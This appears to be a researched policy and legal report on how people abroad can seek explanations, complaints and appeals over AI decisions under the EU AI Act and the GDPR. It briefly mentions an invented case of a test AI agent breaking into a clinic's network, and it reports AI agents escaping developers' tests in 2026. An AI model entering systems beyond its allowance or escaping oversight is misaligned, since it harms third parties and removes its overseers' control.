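# Complaint and appeal channels for people affected by frontier AI systems, and whether foreigners can use them

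## Who is affected, whose decision it is, and how to judge a complaint channel

Complaint and appeal channels are procedures for questioning someone else's decision and asking for an answer, a correction or compensation. Courts, regulators, ombudsperson's offices and company complaints desks all run them. Geography is a problem for channels that deal with artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the frontier AI systems, while people everywhere live with the results. Frontier AI systems are those that run on one of the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An affected person is any person or organisation for whom an AI system, or a decision about AI, has consequences, whether or not they use the system.

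A 2025 United Nations report warned that existing routes to a remedy were struggling to keep up with how fast states and businesses adopt AI. In 2026 the UN human rights office recommended a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions, according to the civil-society project CADE in *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. People can make little use of such a right unless they know who may use it, against whom, and with what effect.

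### Three invented cases

None of the following happened. The cases are inventions, though each of them could be next week's news.

1. A woman in Nairobi applies for a job with an employer in Germany. The employer sorts applications with a screening tool that runs on a US company's model, and it rejects her. She does not know how the tool scored her, or whether anyone read what she sent.
2. A US company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent gets into the network of a clinic in Manila, and the clinic loses patient records. The clinic was never a customer of the company.
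3. A data-centre operator in Malaysia wants to install advanced US chips. The US government refuses the licence, under its chip rule of November 2026, because one of the operator's customers is Chinese. Nobody accuses the operator of breaking a law.

The applicant, the clinic and the operator have no vote in Germany or the United States. They otherwise have little in common, and a channel that suits one may be useless to the others.

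### Whose decision it is

In all three cases, the useful question is who made the decision that led to the harm, because nobody can file a complaint against AI itself.

The Manila clinic's trouble began with a provider, the term for whoever develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. Providers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and how to run it. These decisions are rarely about anyone in particular. In the Manila case, the company decided to test an agent without making any decision about the clinic, whose network happened to be within reach. Some technology companies have set up their own appeal bodies, and Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explains their limits. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, issues reasoned opinions and can make the process less arbitrary, but it cannot show what gives a company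 the right to hold that power. A similar board at an AI developer would probably find it much easier to review a blocked account than the decision to launch a model.

The German employer is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI system in its own work. Its decision names one person, and somebody at the firm can reverse it, so this is the easiest kind of decision to appeal. Appeals get harder when responsibility is spread along the supply chain. Job seekers in the United States sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only supplied software and that its clients did the hiring. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, reports that the court rejected that answer but still lists the case as unresolved.

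States also use AI on foreigners. They can use it to score visa applications, match faces at a border or sift intercepted messages. In these cases the state acts under its own legal powers and often in secret. According to Abiri's review, US legal scholars have found that automated government in their own country produces outputs without comprehensible reasons and records too thin for a judge to examine. Foreigners face these obstacles as well as any that the law imposes on them as foreigners.

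States also set policy on AI itself, such as which chips may leave the country, who may use a restricted model and how fast development may go. A dominant state is one whose control of leading developers, chips or models lets its decisions bind people abroad. A policy of this kind affected the Malaysian operator through a refusal addressed to it, so the operator might persuade officials to reconsider its licence without changing the rule.

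One event can involve several of these decisions. The employer rejected the Nairobi applicant, but a US provider had earlier chosen to offer its model for such work, and another firm may have built the tool the employer used. A body that can correct the rejection may have no authority over the model.

### Why a foreigner might be owed a hearing

The usual argument starts from the principle that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). The more familiar idea that people should have a say in the laws that bind them is too narrow, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A government's fishing quota, for example, binds only its own fishermen but affects other fishermen too. Goodin counted as affected everyone whom any possible outcome might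 affect. He argued that counting only those whom the actual decision affects would be circular, because the decision depends on who votes. His definition means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", which he accepted is impossible. In *Democratically Binding* (2011) he held that an ideal world could justifiably set no limit on who gets a vote, but should still set some limits on what people vote on. His second best was compensation for affected outsiders under international law. This is more relevant to someone with a grievance, because compensation requires a place to claim it.

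The reply is that a government answers to its own citizens, and that democracy depends on this. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that people can be political equals only within a stable group whose members have enforceable rights and some trust in one another. Such groups mostly exist in territorial states, whose representatives know in advance to whom they must answer. If every decision had its own electorate, people would spend most of their political effort arguing over who belonged to it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a different objection, that advocates of global democracy never quite explain what is wrong with affecting someone. This objection is fair, since a better candidate who takes the German job also affects the Nairobi applicant but doesn't owe her a hearing.

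However, Song's argument against giving foreigners an equal share in decisions is compatible with listening to them. She is open to treaties by which states limit the harm they do to outsiders, and to the philosopher David Miller's proposal that one country's representatives should have a voice but not a vote in another's legislature, though she warns that powerful states may treat this as a token gesture. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, argues that governments have a duty to listen. They may put their citizens first, but they must weigh the interests of foreigners whom their policies affect, give them a voice, and accommodate them where that requires no sacrifice. The Malaysian operator's request is unlikely to meet that last condition in the eyes of a government that restricts chips for security reasons. On these arguments, the case for hearing foreigners is fairly strong and the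 case for letting them overrule a state is weak. The case for a hearing is also stronger for the applicant and the clinic, who can each point to something that happened to them, than for a person who, like a large part of humanity, objects to the pace of AI development.

### What a person can file

The terms for what such a person might seek are easy to confuse, but the differences matter in practice. The Nairobi applicant, for example, could ask for an explanation of how and why the decision was reached. She might learn that the tool marked her down for a gap in her employment. She may need that information for the next step, but she still would not have the job.

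She could make a complaint, meaning she tells an authority that somebody broke a rule and asks it to act. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, provides for such complaints. If the authority agrees with her, it might fine the employer or order it to change its practice. Her own application could still stay rejected, because the authority's job is to enforce the rule, and any help to her is incidental.

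She probably wants an appeal, which is a request that someone review this particular decision and change it. The reviewer needs the power to replace the decision, and few people outside courts and public agencies have that power over a private employer.

An incident report is a notice that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, made so that others can learn or respond. The Manila clinic has good reason to write one, because the next clinic may be safer if a competent body reads it. But the report will not restore the clinic's records, and the definition does not require anyone to compensate the clinic for them.

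An ombudsperson is an independent official who receives and investigates complaints and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. *Pillar 3*, from the non-profit organisation Shift, reproduces the chapter on remedies from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which lists ombudsperson's offices, courts and labour tribunals among the bodies through which a state can offer redress. That redress can include apologies, compensation, fines and guarantees that the harm will not recur. An ombudsperson's recommendation is more likely to lead to an apology than to compensation.

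Anyone who wants a court or authority to act must also have standing, the legal entitlement to bring a complaint or case. A complaint or case brought without standing fails regardless of its merits.

### Five questions to ask of a channel

Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, describes accountability as a relationship in which one party can demand a report from another and can impose costs on it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must recognise the standards and the right of one to judge the other. Most organisations answer to whoever gave them their power or money, which Keohane calls internal accountability. External accountability runs to the people whom their actions affect. The World Bank answers to its rich member states, and whether it answers to poor farmers in developing countries is another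 matter. The applicant, the clinic and the operator are all in the position of the farmers. Five questions show whether a channel improves it:

1. May a foreigner file?
2. Does the channel reach this decision-maker?
3. Can it obtain evidence?
4. Can it bind?
5. What does refusal cost the decision-maker?

The Guiding Principles contain a better-known checklist, under which a channel outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. These are sensible tests of how a process treats the people who use it. The five questions put more weight on power, because a channel could do well on those tests and still have no power over a company or government that declines to cooperate.

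Whether a foreigner may file depends on standing and on the law's territorial scope, meaning the places, people and conduct it covers. The Guiding Principles ask each state to provide a remedy for abuses within its territory or jurisdiction, but the Manila clinic could take a long time to establish which state that is. People who have a right to file may still be unable to use it. The commentary to the Principles lists barriers including language, cost, distance, fear of reprisal and not knowing that the channel exists.

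Whether a channel can enforce its decisions against a foreign company is a separate question, as the dispute over Clearview AI shows. Several European data protection authorities have fined this US company, which sells face recognition. Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction because it has no representation or clients in Europe. People in its database could complain to their own authorities and win, but the authorities could not collect the fines.

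The most instructive of the 43 disputes on evidence and binding force is a domestic one. The US state of Idaho used a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When recipients challenged cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued instead that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully complied. Because these plaintiffs were residents with lawyers in their own country's courts, a foreigner who obtains a binding order should not expect faster compliance.

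The last point is leverage, the ability to make a decision-maker change course because refusing would harm it. In 2020 British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their school-leaving exams. The harm was obvious, the government had another way to award grades, and the matter was over within the year. Google employees who protested against Project Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government, failed because the contract does not let Google withdraw its services. Pi and colleagues found that strength on one point did not make up for weakness on another. For example, a large coalition could not replace an enforceable law. They studied well-documented disputes that had drawn public attention, so their sample leaves out complaints that failed without publicity, and the usual chance of success is presumably lower.

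The fifth question is hardest when it concerns a dominant state. Keohane considers extremely powerful states virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it, and names the United States as the chief case. The one way he sees to influence them is criticism from abroad, which can give arguments and moral support to a government's opponents at home and worry people who care about the country's reputation. His example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo, where the American public reacted mildly and the stronger reaction elsewhere kept attention on the issue. The example illustrates his claim but does not test it, and a data-centre operator with a Chinese customer may not get the sympathy that prisoners do.

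## Getting an explanation of an AI-assisted decision

People can ask for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision only if they know AI was involved, and organisations often use it without telling anyone. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it from a university paper in October 2018. A two-line rejection would not tell the Nairobi applicant whether AI was used either.

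### Finding out that AI was involved

The notice duty that fits her case, in Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. High-risk systems are those used in fields that the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring. Under recital 93, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, deployers should also tell people about their right to an explanation, but Article 26(11) does not mention that right. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, recommend reading the duty broadly enough to include telling people about this right. The applicant cannot rely on the duty until it starts on 2 December 2027.

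Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the notice duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric features. They must also disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. A job applicant would therefore learn that a chatbot had interviewed her, but not that software had screened her CV.

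The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly closes this gap by requiring organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with serious effects, usually in a privacy notice. The employer's notice is the first place for the applicant to look. Even if the notice does not mention AI, the employer may have used it, because the duty does not cover tools that only advise a recruiter.

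### Who can use Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but a request has to meet all of the article's several conditions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

A deployer must have made the decision, so the applicant writes to the German employer, not to the US company whose model the tool uses. It is harder to know whom to ask when one firm runs the system and another makes the final choice. Hospes and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone company that buys a customer's credit score and then refuses a contract. They think the customer can probably demand the explanation from the credit agency, because the agency runs the system and its score is itself a preparatory decision. The Manila clinic has no claim, since nobody used an AI system to make a decision about it.

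The system must also be on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. For hiring, the list covers tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, according to the German-language legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025). Other entries include credit scoring, the grading of students, decisions on public benefits, and migration and border control. Article 86 does not cover one group on the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure.

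Some systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) because they do not materially influence decisions, such as a tool that only polishes work a person has already finished. Most commentators think that people have no right to an explanation in these cases. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the system as a whole is exempt. But they think the deployer of a high-risk system should have to give an explanation even if it says it used the system only for something minor, since any deployer could otherwise defeat a request by making that claim. The exemption should rarely matter in hiring, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is a form of profiling.

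The right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the system's output. How heavily it must have relied on the output is disputed, because recital 171 limits the right to decisions based "mainly" on it, a word that does not appear in Article 86. Hospes and colleagues give priority to the binding text and argue that the output need only have played more than an incidental part in the result, even if a person made the final decision. If they are right, an employer cannot avoid explaining its decision by having a recruiter approve the tool's shortlist.

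The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A legal effect creates, ends or changes someone's legal position. A job rejection may not do that, but it could well count as a similarly significant effect. The GDPR contains the same phrase, and its recitals give online recruiting without human involvement as an example.

Finally, the person must consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is her own view, she does not have to prove the harm before she gets an explanation, but she does have to name a right. For example, if the tool marked her down for a gap in employment that she had spent raising a child, she could point to sex discrimination. It is less certain that a purely financial loss is enough, because the European Parliament's draft of the article also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being"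 and the final text does not.

The word "person" may include companies. Hospes and colleagues find arguments on both sides but advise deployers to assume it does. They give the example of a small firm that loses a vital loan because of an AI credit score. However, few companies would benefit, because most entries in Annex III concern natural persons.

### What the deployer must explain

The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the German employer would have to tell the applicant when in the procedure it used the tool and why. It would also have to tell her how free the recruiter was to depart from the tool's result, and whether the recruiter did so.

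The Act does not define the "main elements", so they are harder to pin down. They certainly include the chief reasons for the decision. It is uncertain whether they include the data that went into the system, because the Parliament's draft required "related input data" and the lawmakers dropped those words. Hospes and colleagues argue that deployers must disclose the data anyway. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and people can hardly object that an employer used wrong information if they don't know what information it used. This argument is sensible, though an employer's lawyer would certainly cite the deletion against it.

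Scholars also disagree about whether an explanation should include weights, meaning how much each factor counted. Hospes and colleagues would include them because they can reveal discrimination. They report that Philipp Hacker would generally leave them out unless they are among the main elements of the particular decision. Nobody in this debate expects an employer to disclose the whole algorithm.

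Article 86 sets no deadline and has no rule on cost. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, which normally require organisations to answer free of charge within one month and allow two more months if the request is complex.

Article 86 also has two general exceptions. EU or national law may restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The second exception makes Article 86 a fallback for cases that the GDPR does not cover.

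### When the right applies

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force days earlier, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. It neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026.

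An employer could object that the right has nothing to apply to yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes listed systems high-risk is Article 6(2), in Section 1 of Chapter III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes the classification rules among those that start in December 2027. The best answer is that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so a reader can identify the systems without Article 6. Lawmakers could also have postponed Article 86 when they changed other dates in the Act.

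Article 111(2), which the amendment rewrote, is a bigger problem for the applicant. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new start date, "this Regulation shall apply to operators" only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Operators include deployers, and "this Regulation" includes Article 86. Every screening tool in use in December 2026 was in use before that start date. Taken literally, the paragraph means nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before 2 December 2027, and afterwards people can do so only if the tool is new or significantly redesigned.

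The exemption could last for years. According to recital 39 of the amendment, it depends on when the provider first put that type and model of system on the market, so an employer that buys an old design in 2029 would still benefit. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 111(2) can also be read more narrowly, as exempting old systems only from the technical and organisational requirements of Chapter III. Recital 39 gives this reading some support because it mostly concerns certification and providers' duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte also describe the exemption as one from "the high-risk obligations". The Bavarian business association vbw, in *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the transition rule to deployers as well as providers, which helps employers. Neither White & Case nor SRD discusses Article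 86 by name, so their general statements about dates do not settle the question.

The better view is that Article 86 itself has applied since August 2026, but the literal wording of Article 111(2) gives almost every deployer a strong defence. A person who needs an answer before December 2027 should rely mainly on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as well. After that date, the defence may depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Companies that build tools on frontier models often replace the underlying model, and an applicant could argue that a new model is a new design.

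The first questions about Article 86 to reach the EU Court of Justice may do little to clarify it. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that they come from a Sofia court, in a case about a customer who did not pay his phone bills. He argues that the company calculated his fees automatically and owes him an explanation under Article 86. The Sofia court referred 17 questions in November 2024, long before the article applied. A billing system also does not obviously fit any entry in Annex III, so the judges could decide the case without saying much about hiring or credit.

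### The data-protection route

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and have a human look at the case. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

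Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision is still covered if a recruiter rubber-stamps a machine's results, because the human involved needs the training and authority to depart from them. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the common view was that a genuine individual check took a decision outside Article 22, even if the person checking tended to trust the machine.

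The EU Court of Justice reduced this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

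The Court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 when the score largely determines whether somebody else enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Without this ruling, she might not have been entitled to an explanation of the logic from either company, since SCHUFA could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it had not calculated the score.

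The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning should also apply to hiring. If a screening firm scores the Nairobi applicant and the employer rejects everyone below a certain mark, the score probably counts as the decision, even if the employer sends the rejection. If a recruiter reads her application and treats the score as one of several factors, Article 22 probably does not apply.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun and Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the rating. The firm argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

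According to the Court, the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor an account of every step in the calculation is enough, because an ordinary person would struggle to understand them. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the Nairobi applicant, the explanation could be "without the two-year gap, you would have reached the interview".

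In the EU, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The person may still never see the weights. The plaintiffs in Idaho, by contrast, had to work around a trade secret claim.

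Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that *SCHUFA* removed much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act, although by their account Wendehorst's own earlier proposals led at least indirectly to Article 86. They still think Article 86 must cover somewhat more than the GDPR, because otherwise lawmakers would have had no reason to adopt it. The main addition is decisions that a human really did make, but in which a machine's output played an important part. Article 86 is also not limited to personal data, as the GDPR is, but it gives no right to have the decision reviewed.

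The GDPR may also change. White & Case noted after the July amendment that the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating separate proposals to amend the GDPR.

### A request from Nairobi

The applicant does not need to know which law applies before she writes. She can cite both and leave the employer to explain why it won't answer a question. Her request might look like this:

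> I applied for the post of accounts assistant on 3 November, and you rejected me on 10 November. Under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the EU AI Act, please answer these questions within one month.
>
> 1. Did an AI system score, rank or filter my application?
> 2. What result did it give for me, and what did your staff do with it?
> 3. Which information about me did the system use? Please send me a copy.
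> 4. Which factors counted most against me, and what change in my information would have led to a different result?
> 5. Will a person with authority to change the decision reconsider it? I would like to comment first.
> 6. What data did the developer use to train the underlying model, and how did it test the model for bias before releasing it?
>
> If another company produced the score, please tell me which one. If you withhold anything as a trade secret, please tell me what it is, so I can ask the data protection authority to examine it.

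The employer might argue that neither law protects someone who lives in Kenya. The duties below exist only if that objection, which concerns territorial scope, fails. The last column also assumes that Article 86 already applies to the tool. "Automated" means that the decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, including when a recruiter simply follows the score.

| Question | Must the employer answer under the GDPR? | Must it answer under Article 86? |
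|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of AI | Yes, if the decision was automated | Yes |
| 2. Result and human role | The result, yes, because it is personal data; the human role is less certain | The human role, yes; the exact score is less certain |
| 3. Information used | Yes, for her personal data, whether or not the decision was automated | Disputed |
| 4. Factors and changes | Yes, if the decision was automated | The main factors, yes; their weights are disputed |
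| 5. Human review | Yes, if the decision was automated and relied on a contract or consent | No |
| 6. Training and testing | No | No |

The third question is the most reliable because she has a right to a copy of her data however the employer reached its decision. The copy may also include a score or a recruiter's note that shows a tool was involved. If the employer refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or, under Article 85 of the AI Act, to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act for most AI systems.

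### What one explanation leaves out

Neither law obliges the employer to answer the sixth question, and the employer probably could not answer it anyway. The model's developer knows how the model was trained and tested, but the employer knows only what the tool's seller chose to pass on. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The applicant is not a party to that agreement and has no claim to what the companies exchange.

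Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover a system's design choices and the reasons for using it. An EU expert group had recommended that people seriously affected by a decision receive both, but Article 86 mostly provides the local kind. Schmude and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using the example of an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to look for fraud. The experts stressed that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system is at odds with trustworthy AI. A benefit recipient might understand exactly why the algorithm flagged her and still have no way to question the agency's decision to score recipients.

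Even a local explanation can be hard to produce when a tool runs on a large language model. The employer could ask the model why it gave a low score, but the plausible reason it generated would not be a record of the computation behind the score. A better method is to fill in the employment gap, run the application again several times because the output can vary, and compare the scores. This would also come close to the kind of answer the Court described in *Dun and Bradstreet*.

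Suppose the test shows that the applicant was denied an interview because of the gap. The model may have picked up a bias against gaps from its training data, the tool's maker may have instructed it to mark gaps down, or the employer may have chosen that setting. A different company would be responsible in each case, but the test result would be the same. She would learn even less from it about why the US developer released the model for this kind of work.

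## Lodging a complaint with European authorities

If the German employer ignores the Nairobi applicant's letter, or its answer suggests that it broke the law, she can complain to a public authority. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to believe that someone infringed the Act. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a trade union or a rival company could also file. The article doesn't mention nationality or residence, but a complaint from abroad still depends on the Act's territorial scope.

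### What Article 85 gives a complainant

The authority has few obligations to the complainant. It must take complaints "into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and handle them under its own procedures, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Market surveillance is the system by which EU countries check toys, machines and other products already on sale. Authorities decide what to check according to risk, and consumer complaints are one of several factors they consider. The applicant's complaint about a screening tool will probably count for more if other people have complained about the same tool.

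Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate a particular complaint, decide it or reply by a set date. It also gives complainants no right to a hearing, access to the file or compensation. National administrative law may give them more, but this varies by country.

Others involved in the same process have stronger rights than complainants. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems. If a national authority asks it to look into a company's system, the office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The accused company can see the evidence against it, though *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules from October 2026 would allow this only through outside advisers. Lawmakers gave complainants such limited rights because they believed EU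 and national law already provided effective remedies, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*.

A complaint must also allege a breach of a rule that already applies. Most duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, so a complaint today that the tool's maker tested it badly would fail. The applicant would have a much better case if the employer had used interview software to read her emotions, because the Act already bans that in the workplace and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

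Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. This is the Act's newest ban and may be the one that ordinary people rely on most. People can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

An employer that refuses to give an explanation under Article 86 is less exposed to penalties. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain articles, but Article 86 is not one of them, so any penalty for refusing depends on national law.

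### Choosing between the AI Office and a national authority

Where to complain depends on who built the system and whom the complaint accuses. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model the system uses. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise all other AI systems.

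A complainant can usually find the right place by answering these questions in order:

1. Is the complaint about how an organisation used a system that another company provided? It goes to a national authority, unless the two belong to the same group.
2. Is the system part of a designated platform or search engine? A complaint about its provider goes to the AI Office.
3. Did the system's provider, or a company in its group, also develop the model? The complaint goes to the AI Office, with the exceptions below.
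4. In any other case, the complaint goes to a national authority.

Under the exceptions to the third rule, national authorities remain responsible for some systems even if one company built everything. The exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and for the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the AI Office's complaint form lists fewer exceptions than the Act does, but the Act prevails.

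The Nairobi applicant's employer bought its tool from a firm that had built it on a US company's model, so a German authority oversees both the employer and the toolmaker. If the US company had made the tool itself, she would have to complain about the tool in Brussels and about the employer in Germany.

The national authority may be hard to find. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, not including Germany, and three of the eight entries were provisional. A complainant who cannot find the right body can write to the AI Office, which tells people when a complaint is outside its remit. It may refer the complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents, so it makes sense to give consent at the start.

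### The AI Office's three channels

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). By August 2026 the Office had added a general complaints tool and a channel for downstream providers, which are companies whose AI systems contain a general-purpose model.

| | General complaints tool | Downstream-provider channel | Whistleblower tool |
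|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any person or organisation | Companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders |
| About what | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | A model provider's breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | General-purpose models, and the AI systems that the office supervises |
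| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes |
| Languages | Any official EU language | Any official EU language | Any official EU language |
| What follows | A reference number, notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit, and possibly a referral | A reference number, an examination by the Commission, and notice if the complaint is ineligible | Progress reports and follow-up questions through a secure inbox |

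The general tool for complaints is an online form, in which the European Commission asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. Evidence is welcome but optional. English is an official EU language, so the applicant in Nairobi and the clinic in Manila could file without a translator.

Downstream providers have more to prove. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they email a signed form that explains why they qualify, gives reasons for the complaint and includes enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission keeps their personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the model provider can access that file when defending itself. A small company may well hesitate to complain under its own name about the supplier its product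 depends on.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous while answering the office's questions. An engineer who had worked on the agent that entered the clinic's network would qualify as a whistleblower, but the applicant and the clinic do not.

### The gap for general-purpose models

The general tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the Act's requirements for companies that develop general-purpose models. These companies must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

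A member of the public can use the complaint tool to report that a developer's chatbot failed to disclose that it was a machine, but not to report that the developer barely checked whether the underlying model would help someone attack a hospital.

The gap comes from how the Act divides responsibility. Article 85 covers any infringement, but it sends complaints to a market surveillance authority, and no such authority supervises models. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over them and has it entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 89(2) gives only downstream providers a right to complain about model providers. The firm that made the tool would qualify, but the German employer would not, since it merely uses the tool.

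There is a case for this arrangement, because companies that build on a model know what documents they should have received and can describe a breach precisely, while grievances about chatbot answers could easily overwhelm a small staff. But these companies have narrow interests. A toolmaker may complain about missing documentation because it needs the documents, but it has little reason to complain if an agent from the same developer breaks into a clinic. The people with the strongest grievance about a dangerous model may never have used it, and they have no dedicated channel.

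### Indirect routes to the AI Office

The clinic can still write to the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares that the office would monitor concerns from national regulators and EU citizens (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Such a letter gives its sender no procedural rights, so it is worth looking for someone the office has to answer or is likely to believe.

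National authorities are the most formal option. They may ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers when they need this for their own work. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can also have the AI Office enforce access to that information. The office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Once the duties for hiring tools apply, the Nairobi applicant could benefit from this without knowing it, because her complaint about the tool could lead the German authority to ask about the model. She could not make the authority ask, though, and the four-month deadline for an answer covers requests about AI systems, not about models.

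The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Outsiders can send the experts evidence but have no right to an alert or a reply. Harm to one clinic in Manila would probably not meet the test unless it also pointed to a danger in Europe. The panel does seem to influence the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the panel on 9 October 2026 after AI agents escaped from tests at several developers. The AI Office then followed the panel's advice and sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

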